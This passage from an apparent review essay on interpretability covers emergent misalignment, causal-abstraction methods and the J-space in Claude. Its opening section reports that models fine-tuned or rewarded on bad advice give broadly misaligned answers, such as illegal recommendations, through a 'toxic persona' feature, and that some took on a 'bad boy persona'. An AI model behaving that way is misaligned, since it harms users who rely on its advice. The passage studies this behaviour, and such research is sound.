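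Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from ordinary text. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, and they behave badly in other ways too. Three of their other results support this:

- The effect also occurred when they rewarded models for bad answers instead of showing them examples. A reward is a single number and carries little information, so it probably strengthened something the model already had.
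- It occurred in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the narrow training did more than undo that.
- It was easy to reverse. After 35 short training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, and the same amount of training on good health advice left 0.5%.

The feature could also change before the behaviour did. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

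Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a state that represents a broad category. The toxic persona feature connects answers on many subjects and is separate from the words of any particular answer. But it does not correspond exactly to "misaligned". Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which one of the sarcasm features did increase. No single feature produced the same mixture of faults as any of the fine-tuned models had. The category seems to involve several overlapping states, rather like games in the Canberrans' example.

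The experiments also do not show what pattern in a text activates the feature. Wang and colleagues note that the words on which such features are active have no obvious connection with what the features seem to represent. They say that it might take circuit analysis to understand how the features interact with each other and with the model's inputs and outputs.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

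All these interventions depend on how researchers choose to divide up a network's activity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory for interpreting such interventions. Researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its steps to some part of the network's activity. If changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network, the algorithm describes the network. The theory is meant to prevent explanations that sound plausible but are unrelated to what happens inside the network.

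Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this test can become too easy to pass. Because a representation may be spread over many units, researchers first transform the activity into new variables, make their change there, and transform it back. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the transformation can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

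- The possible inputs can be counted, as sentences can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can produce any of the possible outputs, given suitable activity.
- The network has enough units and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated transformation can recover the input from the layer's activity, compute the algorithm's next step itself, and set the activity so that the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. Pimentel, also an author of this paper, had made a similar point about probes.

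Such transformations can be learned in practice. In one test, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then chooses between them. Sutter and colleagues matched it perfectly to models that could not do the task because their weights were still random. In a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer transformation gave a near-perfect match at every stage of training, although the model began to answer correctly only after about 3,000 steps.

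One reply is to allow only linear transformations, which can rotate the activity but not perform complicated calculations on it. On the sentence task, the linear match was poor at first and improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should if it depended on what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear transformations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Restricting the method to them also misses any state that a network stores nonlinearly.

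Another reply is to require the match to hold for new cases. The theorem shows that a perfect transformation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the transformation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A transformation that had captured how the model processes names in general should have worked on the new names too. This check is useful but incomplete, because in the main experiments the transformations did work on test examples they had not been trained on.

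The objection also has less force when the transformation isn't trained to produce the right output. Sutter and colleagues trained theirs on the answers that the algorithm would give after each change. Li and colleagues trained their Othello probes only to read the board, and then used the network's predictions as a separate test. If the probes had worked out the board without the network's help, there would be no particular reason to expect edits based on them to lead to the right legal moves. Nanda and colleagues used a standard mathematical transformation instead of training one, and ten directions accounted for almost everything the network did.

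Li and Zhang discuss a related problem in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). Some researchers break a network's output down into contributions from combinations of input features, and call the combinations with large contributions "concepts". The contributions always add up to the output, whatever the network has learned, so even a category assigned by coin toss has a breakdown. For the category "at least two of three features present", each pair of features contributes 1 and all three together contribute −2. An input with two features present (110) therefore gets 1, and an input with all three (111) gets 3 − 2 = 1.

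Li and Zhang therefore require, besides a good fit, that the output depend on only a few combinations, that the same ones recur in different members of a category and in separately trained networks, and that each consistently favour the same answer. Most of the networks they trained met these conditions, with about 20 to 80 important combinations per input. This is good evidence that the networks' behaviour follows regular patterns. But the contributions are calculated only from the outputs for complete and partly masked inputs, so they are identical for the single threshold unit and the network of pairs, and cannot show whether a combination has its own internal state.

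### Using a state and reporting it

People can often apply a category without being able to describe what they are doing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Claude, Anthropic's language model. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's activity that most directly makes it likely to say that word then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. They call the activity made up of these small combinations of directions the J-space.

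Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

To test whether the J-space has a special role in such reports, they recorded the model's activity for various concepts and split each concept's activity into two parts. The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping this part between two concepts put the swapped-in concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder at the same strength did so in only 5%, and even that effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers.

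Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into their method, because they defined the directions by their effect on what the model says. The directions also affect what the model does silently, which is more surprising. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as a "reportable subframe" of the model's activity. They are outside commentators, but they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the work was in progress.

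The experiment most relevant to categories tested parts of speech. Claude read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked to predict the word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the ten most active words in the J-space at any point in the passage. When asked which part of speech should come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. Past tense gave a similar result. The model can therefore choose a word that fits a grammatical category without activating the state it would use to name that category.

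Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents and uses the property in both cases, and that only its label enters the J-space when the question calls for it. The correct predictions alone do not establish this, because a model could place adjectives correctly by using many separate rules, with no state that represents "adjective". Probing studies of other language models make such a state plausible, but showing that Claude's predictions depend on one would require finding it in Claude and changing it. The label might also be missing from the list because the method measures average effects and is imperfect, as its inventors say.

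A model that does report "adjective" has named the category but not stated the pattern. To state the pattern, it would have to explain what in the surrounding words calls for an adjective, and that explanation might not describe the process that led to its prediction. Similarly, some of the models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. This names the kind of character they were playing but not what makes an answer fit that character.
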